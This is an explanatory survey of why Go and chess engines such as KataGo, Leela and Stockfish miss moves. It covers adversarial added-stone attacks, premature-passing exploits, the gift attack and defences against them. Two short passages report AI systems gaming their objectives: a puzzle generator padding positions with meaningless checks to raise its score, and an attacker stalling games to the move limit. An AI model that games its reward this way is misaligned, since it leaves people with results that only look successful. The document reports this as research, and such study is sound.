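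Another change partly addresses Redecker's point about memory. KataGo now tracks the network's errors during a search, grouping positions mainly by the last two moves and the 5×5 area around the latest one. If deeper search repeatedly shows that the network's first estimates for a group of positions are too high or too low, KataGo corrects its other estimates for that group by about a third of the average error. This added 30 to 60 Elo in ordinary play. It can help with a small tactic that recurs in many branches, but a 5×5 area is much too small to cover the hanezeki and the races around it.

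All of these methods need the relevant position to come up. In the last 40 days of the 2020 run, Wu began to add positions from outside self-play. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks whose data included 5% to 10% external starting positions or "hints". In a hint position, the noise always goes to a particular unexpected move, so the search has to examine it. The network learns to favour the move only if the search rates it well. These networks were possibly slightly weaker against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely occur in such games. Wu hoped that they would do better against other opponents, but had not tested this.

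Work on particular blind spots continued through at least 2025. KataGo's current public run has produced more than 106 million training games, but Wu doubts that adding examples can cover everything. In capturing races alone, the outcome can depend on an enormous number of combinations of shared liberties, eye sizes, kos and sometimes three or four groups at once.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Chess engines miss moves for similar reasons. Gijs van Breukelen composed the best-known test case, but it is named after James Plaskett, an English grandmaster who showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves, at least in a corrected version with one black knight on a different square.

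The solution begins with 1 Nf6+, a knight move to f6 that gives check. Two moves later White plays 3 Bc2+, a bishop check that lets the black king capture the knight. White has given up even more material, and the reward is still a dozen moves away.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero. In the original version, Stockfish did not have 1 Nf6+ among its five best moves at a nominal depth of 30 half-moves. It found the winning move by depth 39, after about 18 minutes on an ordinary processor. In the corrected version, it found the forced mate at depth 37, after 24 minutes. Stockfish searches moves that look bad less deeply than the others, but it repeats the whole search at increasing depth, so it also examines those moves more deeply each time.

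Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate in the corrected version. Of those positions, 92.5% came after 1 Nxe3, a knight capture. It rated White's chances after the winning move at 4.9%.

Leela considered the right first move, 1 Nf6+, at length and still misjudged it. The policy network gave the move a prior of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for the capture, and the search examined about 4.4 million positions after it. Maharaj and colleagues point in particular to the sacrifice at move three, whose benefit appears only once the search has covered the entire mating sequence.

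When Maharaj and colleagues played 1 Nf6+ for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point. If the move had kept its 7.4% share of the original search, Leela would have needed about 74 million positions in total to search 5.5 million after it. So Leela may have been fairly close to solving the puzzle when the test ended. Stockfish was still clearly better at this puzzle, because Leela had already used about 34 times as much computing, by the researchers' estimate. But this is only one puzzle, and both engines have changed a great deal since 2021.

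### A blunder in a championship game

Leela lost a game to this kind of mistake in January 2021, in the final of Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In game 49, it had a slightly worse but defensible position against Stockfish and moved its king into the corner with 78...Kh8 (the dots mark a move by Black). Stockfish rated the rook move 78...Rf4 higher, and its estimate of White's advantage rose from about half a pawn to nearly a full pawn after Leela's move.

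In *Anatomy of a blunder* (2021), the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes reconstructing the decision on his own computer. He let a slightly different version of Leela analyse the position for 94 minutes. Of the 64.2 million positions it examined, 98.9% followed the king move and 0.1% followed the rook move. The king move's share kept growing as the search went on, which Sadler calls tunnel vision.

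However, 0.1% of 64.2 million is about 64,000, which is more than the total for many searches in the Go experiments. Leela did examine the rook move, but it ranked the king move higher, largely because it did not detect the king move's flaw.

The danger was a knight sacrifice, 81 Nf5, which became possible after Leela made two more quick moves. Sadler considers the second of these, 80...Bd7, the fatal mistake, and Leela spent only ten seconds on it. Sadler's version of Leela looked at the sacrifice early on, but after 16,000 positions it had found a defence that seemed good enough and turned to other moves. It had missed White's reply to that defence, 84 Qg5, which offers the queen for nothing. If Black takes the queen, White checkmates two moves later.

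The search misjudged the knight sacrifice because it had neglected the queen sacrifice three moves later. Sadler says strong neural engines are most likely to miss tactics like this queen sacrifice, since giving away the queen is nearly always terrible and the network has learned this from its games. His version of Leela found the knight sacrifice after searching 8.4 million positions. He estimates the Leela in the tournament, on much faster hardware, would have needed about a minute.

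### Generating counter-intuitive puzzles

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how common such moves are, which famous puzzles and lost games don't show. The researchers' aim, though, was to make puzzles that people enjoy. They trained a generative model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to reward positions that passed two tests.

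The best move had to be much better than any alternative, with a gap of at least 0.5 on a scale of winning chances from −1 to 1. It also had to be counter-intuitive. To measure this, the researchers ran Stockfish at increasing depth and recorded when it first found the solution. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the score as

0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · v/9

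where d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the move, up to 50, and v is the value of any piece it captures, with a queen worth 9. The second term lowers the score of captures, which people tend to consider anyway. A position passes if its score exceeds 0.1.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of the model's positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.14% for existing Lichess puzzles. Eight strong players rated a selection of puzzles for counter-intuitiveness on a scale from 0 to 3. The automatically selected puzzles averaged 1.98, compared with 1.70 for Lichess puzzles and 2.05 for puzzles from books, so the automatic score seems to capture some of what people mean by "counter-intuitive".

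The model also learned to exploit the score. Some of its positions delayed Stockfish by giving the defender a series of meaningless checks, which made the solution deeper but no more surprising. The researchers also had to stop it from repeating one successful puzzle and from adding implausible numbers of pieces.

The 2.5% rate is for positions generated by a model trained to produce them. In ordinary Lichess games, the rate was 0.03%, or about one position in 3,300. If a typical game has 80 positions, that is one such position in about every 40 games.

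A strong engine would probably solve most of these positions easily. Under the formula, a winning move that captures nothing qualifies if Stockfish first finds it at depth 7, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The rate at which Stockfish misses moves in a serious game must be far lower. But the method relies on Stockfish to identify the best move, so it cannot count positions that Stockfish never solves.

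The score also doesn't measure which moves a policy network neglects. Feng and colleagues tried adding statistics from AlphaZero's search, which would have brought the score closer to measuring Leela's failures. The addition slightly improved the ranking of the examples they used to tune the score but not of the separate test examples, so they kept the version based on Stockfish alone.

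## Go positions changed by one or two irrelevant stones

An engine can also play a position correctly and then go wrong after someone adds one or two stones that make no difference to the game. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* describes a program that Li-Cheng Lan and five colleagues wrote to find such stones. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Lan and colleagues contrast their examples with ladders, which engines misjudge in ordinary positions with no stones added.

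Their main example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black is to move and can kill a group of white stones by playing E1 (column E, row 1). KataGo chooses this move with 50 simulations. The researchers then added one black stone and one white stone, at B19 and P1 on opposite edges of the board, with Black still to move. E1 still kills the white group, but KataGo now plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up a chance at much more territory. Amateurs can recognise this mistake.

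With the extra stones on the board, the prior of E1 was so low that 50 simulations did not reveal how good the move was.

### Deciding which stones are irrelevant

The researchers looked for added stones that a person would recognise as pointless. They could not require changes too small to notice, because any added stone is visible on a Go board.

Their definition relies on a judge, called the examiner, which was KataGo with a 40-block network and 800 simulations. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the chance that the player to move wins from position s. To test a move a, the program places the stone and adds a pass, so that the same player is to move as before. If F(s, a) is the resulting position, the move is meaningless when

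|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1

In other words, playing the stone leaves its owner's winning chances within ten percentage points of what they would be after a pass. The researchers also required the stone to lie inside one side's territory, as predicted by KataGo's network. Most meaningless moves are there anyway, and people can check them faster. Under area scoring, for example, a player who fills a point deep in their own territory usually gains and loses nothing, because the point counts for them either way.

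The one-stone attack adds a stone and a pass. The two-stone attack adds one stone of each colour, each of which must be meaningless by itself. In both attacks, the examiner's estimate for the changed position, s′, must stay within 0.1 of its estimate for the original.

The examiner might make the same mistake as the engine under test, especially when that engine is also KataGo. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave the examiner a hint, which was the move it had ranked best in the original position. The examiner evaluated the changed position both normally and after that move, and the program kept the result that was better for the player to move. For example, if the examiner first gives Black a 40% chance of winning, but gives White only 10% after Black plays the hinted move, the program uses about 90% for Black.

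### What counts as a successful attack

A value attack tries to make the engine misjudge who is winning. If v is the engine's own estimate, the attack succeeds when

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

The engine must therefore be roughly right about the original position and wrong by at least η about the changed one. The main experiments used η values of 0.5 and 0.7. When the error is more than 0.5, the engine and the examiner always disagree about the winner, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of 50%.

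A policy attack tries to make the engine choose a bad move. On the original board, the examiner must rate the engine's choice within 0.15 of the position's value. On the changed board, the engine's choice must reduce the player's winning chances by at least η. When η is 0.5, such a move normally turns a won game into a lost one.

Lan and colleagues added two conditions to make these mistakes easier for people to check. The engine's original move must still be good on the changed board, and its new move must also be bad on the original board. A person can then compare the same two moves on both boards without working out the best move.

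### Searching backward through a game

Checking every possibility with the examiner would take far too long. A game has about 300 positions with an average of 150 legal moves each, so finding the meaningless moves at 800 simulations per move would take about 36 million network evaluations. After the researchers excluded the meaningful moves and the positions that KataGo's network judged poorly without search, about 600,000 changed positions remained per game, and examining all of them would take another 480 million evaluations.

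The program saves time on the first step by working backward from the end of the game. If a point is still worth playing at move 200, it was probably worth playing at move 199, since it was already empty then. Once the program has classified a move as meaningful, it can usually skip that move in all earlier positions. It couldn't do the same working forward, because a point that matters early may end up deep inside settled territory.

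The researchers prove this rule assuming that the order of the moves doesn't affect the position, that the move played was the best one with or without the extra stone, and that an extra stone never hurts its owner. The best move leaves the value of a position unchanged, so a stone that gains something after that move gains the same amount before it. The assumptions sometimes fail in real games, for example when a stone hurts its owner by filling an eye. But such a failure can only make the program miss a usable stone, because every reported example still has to pass the examiner's tests.

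The second saving comes from the triangle inequality. The examiner's estimates for the two boards can differ by at most 0.1, so a successful value attack must satisfy

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1

The program already has V(s), and computing v(s′) without search takes one network evaluation. If the examiner gives Black an 80% chance of winning on the original board and η is 0.5, the engine's estimate for the changed board must be 40% or lower for the candidate to qualify. If the estimate is 75%, the program can discard the candidate without running the examiner on it. This check removed more than 99% of candidates. In the value attack on KataGo's network with η at 0.5, the program evaluated an average of 6,152 positions per game with the network and 68 with the examiner, which made the search about 80 times as fast.

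The program stops at the first example it finds, so its examples tend to come from late in the game. It tries two stones only when one stone fails, so the two-stone success rates below include the games in which one stone was enough.

### Results without search

The researchers used 99 games from five sources. Three were sets of AlphaGo games: AlphaGo Zero's self-play, its games against an earlier version called AlphaGo Master, and Master's games against human champions. The other two were the finals of the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup, both professional tournaments. The researchers tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, an engine that two of them had helped develop. The table gives the percentage of games in which the attack succeeded against each engine's network without search, with η at 0.5.

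| Engine | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

Many of the errors were much larger than the threshold required. With η at 0.7, up to two stones still caused KataGo to misjudge the position in 94% of games and to choose a losing move in 82%. At 0.9, the rates were 62% and 48%. An error of 0.9 would mean, for instance, giving a player a 5% chance of winning where the examiner gives 95%.

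These are percentages of games, and a game counts as a success if the program found one bad position anywhere in it. To make KataGo's network choose a losing move, the program tested an average of about 128,000 changed positions per game, so a pointless stone chosen at random would almost never have this effect, even though most games contain a position where some stone does. CGI's value network was much more fragile. The program needed to test only about 40 positions per game to make it misjudge the winner.

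Stronger engines did not have more robust value networks. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both use 800 simulations, but KataGo's value network was easier to fool. With η at 0.5, the program tested about 6,000 positions per game against KataGo and about 38,000 against Leela Zero. CGI and ELF OpenGo are about equally strong, but CGI's value network was far more vulnerable.

The test may explain part of KataGo's result. The program skips positions where the engine's and the examiner's evaluations already differ by more than 0.15. When the examiner is KataGo, this probably happens less often with KataGo than with Leela Zero, which would leave more positions in which to attack KataGo. The test cannot easily explain the gap between CGI and ELF OpenGo, though.

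The policy results did correlate with playing strength. Against each of the other three engines, the program tested about 16,000 to 17,000 positions per game before finding a losing move or giving up, roughly an eighth as many as against KataGo.

The attacks worked least often on Master's games against human champions. With η at 0.7, averaged over the four engines, up to two stones produced a losing move in 80% of those games, compared with 96% of the LG Cup finals. The researchers suspected that one-sided games were harder to attack, since Master had won all 60 of its games against the champions. To test this, they had KataGo's 40-block network play a 20-block network, keeping the stronger network at 800 simulations and varying the number for the weaker one. When the 20-block network had five simulations, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as that network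 got more simulations and the games became closer.

Part of this effect comes from the definition of success. A ten-point mistake usually decides a close game, but a player who is 40 points ahead can make the same mistake and still win easily, so it does not count. These figures may therefore understate how often the engine misplays one-sided positions.

### Results with search

The attack takes much longer against an engine that searches, so the researchers tested only KataGo this way. They used the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with η set to 0.5. A search with one simulation is the same as using the network alone.

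| Simulations | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

Lan and colleagues report in their abstract that two stones can make KataGo play a losing move at 50 simulations in 58% of these games. In their results, however, the rate for losing moves is 68%, and 58% is the rate for wrong estimates.

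Both rates are imprecise because there were so few games. The attack produced a losing move in 13 of the 19 games, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

A very small search sometimes did worse than none. One stone was enough to produce a losing move in 84% of games without search and in all games with five simulations. The researchers conclude that such a short search cannot recover from the network's errors. It can also add errors if the value network overrates a bad move that the policy network ranked second.

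By 50 simulations, the one-stone rate for losing moves had fallen to 21%. The researchers defend 50 as a serious test because MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero, was already superhuman with a search of that size. But people who analyse games with KataGo commonly use hundreds or thousands of simulations, and the steep fall between 25 and 50 suggests that these attacks would work much less often with searches that large, though they might still work sometimes. The researchers show one example in which KataGo makes a losing move with 100 simulations, but they do not report a success rate for searches of that size.

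The attack also took much more computation when KataGo used search. Against KataGo at 50 simulations, the policy attack called the examiner about 42,000 times per game, compared with 869 times against the network alone. Each call used 800 simulations, so the examiner needed more than 33 million network evaluations per game, in addition to KataGo's own searches. Extending the test to a larger search would take a lot of computing.

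### Whether people could recognise the mistakes

A mistake identified by the examiner may not be obvious to people, so the researchers showed three amateurs 100 examples picked at random from all their experiments. The amateurs were experienced club players, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan.

The amateurs first judged whether the added stones were pointless. They could tell after a short look in 90% of cases, and they agreed about the rest after more thought and discussion. In one of the harder cases, the added white stone could capture a black stone, which gained White something, but not enough to affect the winning chances. The move still counts as meaningless because the definition is based on the effect on who wins, not the number of points.

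They then judged the engine's moves, with its original choice available for comparison. They could identify the new move as a losing mistake every time when the engine had not used search, but in only 70% of cases when it had. Search tends to eliminate the crudest blunders, so the remaining mistakes are harder to see. If the 70% rate applied to the 13 games in which KataGo chose a losing move at 50 simulations, these amateurs could recognise the mistake in about nine of them.

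(The abstract's claim that 90% of the examples led to an obviously inferior move seems to use the figure for recognising pointless stones.)

Unlike the engine, the amateurs were shown the correct move. The study shows that people can recognise most of these mistakes when someone points them out, but it does not measure how often an amateur would find the right move unaided. A decent amateur would probably find it in the example with E1. In the example with 100 simulations, the researchers say it is hard for a person to verify that KataGo's move is bad, even when comparing it with the right one.

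### Why the latest moves matter so much

The added stones change the board only slightly, but they completely change the most recent moves. These engines' networks receive a short history of the game along with the current position. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, takes in the last eight positions. Lan and colleagues examined their successful policy attacks and concluded that the engines often relied too heavily on the last move.

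In the example with E1, White's last real move had been at E3, two points away. The added stones came after it in the game record. When KataGo was given E3 as the latest real move, its network found E1 even without search.

Move history matters for ko and superko, but otherwise the best move depends only on the board, the scoring rules and whose turn it is. The network's dependence on history comes from training. In a 2025 forum thread started by Hoffmann, *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, the chess programmer Cosmo Bobak quotes Wu's explanation. In self-play, an engine with search chose all the recent moves, and that engine is much stronger than the network alone. The history is therefore useful evidence, and the network learns to predict a next move that makes sense if the previous ones were good.

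Wu illustrates this with a hallway that has a good lever at one end and a bad one at the other. A network that cannot identify the good lever has no basis for choosing left or right. But if a strong searcher has just stepped left, the good lever is probably on the left, and the network should continue that way. This also makes the search more efficient, because it spends less time on self-contradictory plans. In lines where someone has already blundered, the assumption of good play is false, but some inaccuracy is usually acceptable there because the search will reject those lines anyway.

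The two-stone attack violates this assumption in the position where the engine has to move. In the game record, Black could have played E1 but made a pointless move elsewhere, and White then did the same. If both were strong players, that would be good evidence that E1 was not urgent. The one-stone attack may provide even stronger evidence, since it puts a pass in the record and strong players rarely pass while anything important is at stake.

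History can have an equally large effect in chess. In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) gave an early Leela Chess Zero network the same position with and without the preceding moves. Black could win White's queen by moving a bishop to b4, a square that a knight had just begun to protect. The bishop move had a prior of 19.3% with the history and 0.31% without it. When a pawn move had protected b4 instead, the priors were 18.4% and 0.74%. When Black's previous move had not protected b4, the history did not raise the prior. The network had apparently learned to consider moves to squares that the player had just protected, which is often sensible. Without the history, Leela missed the threat and allowed the bishop move after searching about 2,000 positions.

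Another user objected that the comparison was unfair because Leela had always trained with the history. That is true, and it makes the result relevant here, because the network had learned to depend on the history and did badly without it. In the Go attacks, the information the network depends on is present but misleading.

### Reducing the dependence on history

The researchers tried a simple remedy for KataGo's network. They kept the position the same but rearranged the last four moves, so that the two latest ones no longer came last. If the new order was legal, they ran the network on both versions and averaged the two sets of priors:

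p_robust = (p_original + p_reordered) / 2

On the AlphaGo Zero games with η at 0.5, averaging reduced the success rate of the one-stone policy attack from 84% to 58% of games, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Both reduced rates were lower than those against KataGo with a search of 25 simulations, although averaging takes only two network evaluations.

This supports the explanation based on the last move, but the attack still worked in 17 of the 19 games with up to two stones. It may have worked because the added stones were still among the last four moves in the reordered version, so the recent history still looked strange. The average also gives the original, misleading priors half the weight.

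KataGo's *gtp example*, a sample configuration file, includes a setting that makes the engine ignore the moves before the position being analyzed, to limit the effect of "bad or bogus move sequences" on its predictions. This matters because people often use KataGo to review amateur games in which both sides have made pointless moves. The documentation for KataGo's analysis engine also advises against inventing a move order for a position that has no history, but recommends supplying the real moves when they are known, both for the ko rules and because the network may use them.

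Nobody seems to have run the added-stone attack with this option switched on. If the attack then mostly failed, that would show that the misleading history had caused most of the errors. If it still worked, the unusual stones themselves would be the more likely cause.

### Inconsistent value estimates

The dependence on the last move is an explanation for the bad moves, but it is less clear that it explains the wrong estimates of who is winning. In one amateur game, one added stone changed a value network's estimate by more than 90 percentage points.

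Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, suggest that such failures come from two weaknesses in AlphaZero's training. It rewards accurate priors and accurate value estimates separately without requiring them to agree, and the value network generalises poorly to positions rarely or never reached in training. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero played perfectly, but in some positions its value network confidently predicted a loss for a player who could win, even when its policy network had picked the winning move. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

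The remedy changes training in two ways. The engine sometimes chooses its move by looking one step ahead with the value network, which pushes the two outputs towards agreement. It also trains on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the outputs by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%.

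This is a plausible explanation for the value attacks, since a pointless stone in settled territory can easily produce a position unlike those in training. But Grupen and colleagues tested their remedy only on two sizes of tic-tac-toe and on Connect Four, and not against added stones. A method that works in a game with a few thousand positions may do much less on a 19×19 Go board.

### The same attack in NoGo

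Lan and colleagues also tried their method on NoGo, which uses the same kind of board and stones as Go but forbids captures. A player with no legal move loses. Because NoGo has no human experts, they used a weaker program to check whether the mistakes were simple. The program ran a conventional Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations and no neural network.

The attack targeted an AlphaZero-style network playing without search on a 9×9 board, and the same network with 800 simulations served as the examiner. This game has no territory in the Go sense, so the rule that added stones must lie inside territory was dropped. The target network had won all 1,000 of its games against a weaker program. Even so, in 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found a position in which the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could recognise.

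This result shows that the problem is not specific to Go tactics. It also doesn't rely on people who have seen the right answer. But it involves a small game and a network without search, so it doesn't show how well a larger search would resist the attack.

### Whether these positions matter in real games

Wang and colleagues object that the attack's history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo chose a poor move on its previous turn. They also argue that an attacker who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

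The second objection is correct if the aim is to beat KataGo, but Lan and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether engines, like people, can choose a decent move from any legal position. How the position arose doesn't matter for that test. The first objection is more serious. If the network depends on the history being good play, a false history is a defective input, and the resulting errors are weaker evidence that the network misjudges the board position itself.

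An opponent also cannot add these stones at will during a game, because it controls only its own moves and both attacks require the engine to waste a turn first, either by playing a pointless stone or by passing. Lan and colleagues say they found no systematic way to steer an engine into the positions they discovered, and suggest training an opponent to do so.

They also suggest training engines on the examples, which the attack can produce automatically, but this might protect an engine only against stones similar to the ones it has seen. Tseng and colleagues tested defences against loops of stones, so their results do not show whether training on added stones has this limit. There seems to be no published replication of the added-stone attack on newer KataGo networks, and no test of a defence trained specifically against it.

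## Premature passing and other Go losses without a cyclic group

Trained opponents have beaten KataGo in complete games, which the added-stone attack has not done. Some of these wins did not involve a loop of stones. In the best-known case, KataGo passes too early and the game ends while it is behind.

### How KataGo loses by passing

Wang and colleagues found premature passing before the cyclic exploit. They trained an opponent against fixed copies of KataGo playing without search, using about 0.3% as many training steps as KataGo had taken. The opponent secures one corner, leaves some stones in the area KataGo is surrounding, and waits. KataGo passes, and the opponent passes too, which ends the game.

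A 5×5 board is enough to show the trick. KataGo is White (O), the opponent is Black (X), and there is no komi.

```
.  X  O  X  .
.  .  O  X  .
O  O  O  X  X
.  .  O  X  .
.  X  O  X  .
```

White's stones form one group with a separate space in each left-hand corner, so the group is alive. The two black stones in those corners are dead because White can capture each in two moves. Two human players would remove them and count 15 points for White (seven stones and eight points of territory) and 10 for Black.

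Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the two dead stones stay on the board and the empty points around them count for neither player. White therefore has only its seven stones, while Black has eight stones and four points of territory and wins 12 to 7. If White had captured the two stones before passing, it would have won.

(The rules in these experiments did remove some dead stones automatically, but only from territory so secure that its owner could keep passing and never lose it. In the diagram, Black could capture the whole white group with four moves in a row, so the two black stones stay.)

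In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network, playing without search, passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, but a pass by its opponent would have made it lose by about 86. The predicted margin looks similar to the score after removing the dead stones, although nobody seems to have checked this.

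The opponent's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge these positions well. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from the positions in its self-play games.

### Why a little search helps

The opponent won 99.9% of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo ran eight simulations a move, the opponent's win rate dropped to about 15%. A slower version of the opponent, which took KataGo's search into account when planning its moves, won 88% at eight simulations but 8% at 16. The trick no longer worked by 32 simulations.

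KataGo makes the first of the two passes that end the game, so it has to look only one move further to see that passing loses. Once a simulation reaches the opponent's pass, the game is over and the search uses the actual result instead of the value network's estimate.

When KataGo's search was limited to at most four simulations, even a program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 55% of its games as White. Komi decided most of these wins. The trained opponent won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so its strategy was more effective than playing random edge moves.

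*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a similar failure in a DeepMind team's own copy of AlphaZero. Its opponent keeps playing until the board is almost full. AlphaZero predicts a win right up to the end, then passes and loses under computer scoring. The researchers say that people would remove the dead stones and award AlphaZero the game.

Search helped less in that case. AlphaZero's policy network gave passing a very low prior, so the search hardly explored it until late in the game. When it did, the value network rated the pass as a certain win. In one example, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win, but the pass had already received so many simulations that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues found an effective exploit at every search size they tried, although the exploit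 took longer to learn against larger searches.

Wang and colleagues trained their passing opponent only against KataGo without search. An opponent trained against KataGo with a small search might have found a version of the trick that still worked, so KataGo's safety at 32 simulations is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A simple fix

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own completely secure territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill its own eyes. The passing opponent lost all 1,600 games against this version.

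The change made KataGo only about 30 Elo points weaker. The modified version won 45.6% of 1,000 games against the original without search and 46.1% at 2,048 simulations. It is more annoying for people to play against, because it keeps playing long after the result is clear. The change also prevents only this one mistake, and the next opponent that the researchers trained discovered the cyclic exploit.

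Tseng and colleagues still enabled this fix when training opponents against KataGo with fewer than 100 simulations, so that the opponents would not simply relearn the passing trick. A related setting makes KataGo more reluctant to pass, which was a disadvantage against one of their cyclic attackers. This attacker starts the game by passing several times. When it plays Black, KataGo could win immediately on komi by passing too, but the setting prevents this.

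### Whether the passing wins count

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit because it works only under computer scoring. Under human rules, players who disagree about which stones are dead can play on or ask a referee. By those rules, KataGo had won and its decision to pass was sensible.

Another suggestion was that KataGo passed because it was imitating human etiquette. KataGo has an optional setting that encourages it to pass when a game is nearly over, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off. They reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. The network receives the rules as part of its input, so it should be able to adjust its play to them.

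The claim about training is true but a little weaker than it sounds, because KataGo trained on many randomly chosen combinations of rules. The combination used in these experiments was at least as common as any other, but Wu estimated that it made up only a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% including variants whose differences do not matter here.

The researchers are right that KataGo made a mistake. A beginner who knew that every stone on the board would count could capture the stray stones before passing, and KataGo usually did so itself when given a few more simulations. But the critics are right that these games do not show KataGo misjudging which groups were alive, and someone using it to analyse human games would have had little reason to worry about them. The cyclic exploit is much stronger evidence of a blind spot, because KataGo's stones are actually captured.

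One of the researchers, who was close to a beginner, also tried to copy the strategy by hand. This failed against KataGo as configured for the experiments. It worked against a KataGo bot on a public server, which also played without search, and the researcher won by 18.5 points under computer scoring. This win supports the critics, since the bot's owner had turned on the setting for friendlier passing, which makes it pass as people do.

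### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found another way to beat KataGo without a cyclic group, and this one does not depend on how the players count dead stones. They trained an opponent against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had already trained on cyclic positions for a year. They named it the gift attack because KataGo repeatedly gives this opponent two stones for no good reason.

The attack, again against KataGo as White, uses a pattern Go players call "sending two, returning one". The pattern involves three adjacent points in a row. Black's stones or the edge of the board enclose the two on the left, and White's stones or the edge enclose the one on the right.

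```
Before the gift:        .  O  .
White adds a stone:     O  O  .
Black captures both:    .  .  X
White recaptures:       .  O  .
```

The last line is identical to the first. If nothing else on the board has changed, White's recapture would repeat an earlier position, and the superko rule forbids it. White has to play somewhere else first. The opponent has arranged the surrounding stones so that this delay brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo's large lead disappears. (Under the version of superko that also considers whose turn it is, the recapture would normally be legal, because White was to move before the gift and Black is to move after the recapture.)

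White can avoid this by playing on the right-hand point, which connects its stone to the rest of its group. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would do that. The gift would be pointless even without superko, because at best White would get back to where it started.

KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, but only in the position being evaluated. When KataGo offers the gift, the recapture is still two moves away, so the input doesn't mark it. KataGo's ladder inputs have a similar limitation, although a search only a few moves deep is enough to find the problem with the gift.

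The opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is well above human level. Training the opponent took about 6% as much computing as training KataGo. It used 600 simulations a move itself, but this slight advantage does not seem to explain its success. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of this opponent and of two others that use cyclic groups, and even without any search the three won between 13% and 29% of their games.

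The gift attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more, with a steep fall above 1,024 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the attack has to meet two conflicting requirements. KataGo must value the local area enough to play there, but must not search the next few moves closely. If there are good moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of those. If there are none, its search follows the opponent's local replies and finds the danger.

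Pelrine ran into this problem when trying the attack by hand. Pelrine could fairly easily get KataGo to make the mistake when it used one simulation, but had more trouble keeping the game close enough for the mistake to decide the result. Several attempts at 256 and 512 simulations failed. In the cyclic exploit, the attacker can delay the final capture for almost any number of moves after the decisive mistake, which makes the capture much easier to hide from a large search.

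During training, the attacker also learned to avoid losing by dragging games out with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that only looked won, so they began to count games that reached the limit as losses. The share of such games fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero. This should weaken the objection to the attack about unrealistic scoring.

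### How well training fixed the gift attack

Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The same attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 simulations, so its true win rate was probably below about 1.5%.

The attacker was highly specialised from the beginning. It won no games against a KataGo network from June 2022, even when that network used only four simulations. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions the attack produces. The weakness had apparently existed for some time, and the attacker had learned to lead only one particular network into those positions.

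The May 2024 network's perfect record against this attacker shows that KataGo had learned to handle it, but not whether a newly trained attacker could make a similar trick work. Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent against that network, but it started as a cyclic attacker and kept using loops. Of the attacks they report against defended networks, only the gift attack doesn't use a loop. Another attacker started from the same early, non-cyclic program as the gift attack but faced a different defended network, and it also ended up using a loop.

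### Other losses without a loop

Wang and colleagues also hand-built a position that KataGo often misplays. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them to surround a large white group. Neighbouring columns have two empty points between them, so whenever White plays on one, Black must answer on the other. A person can follow this rule without calculation. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

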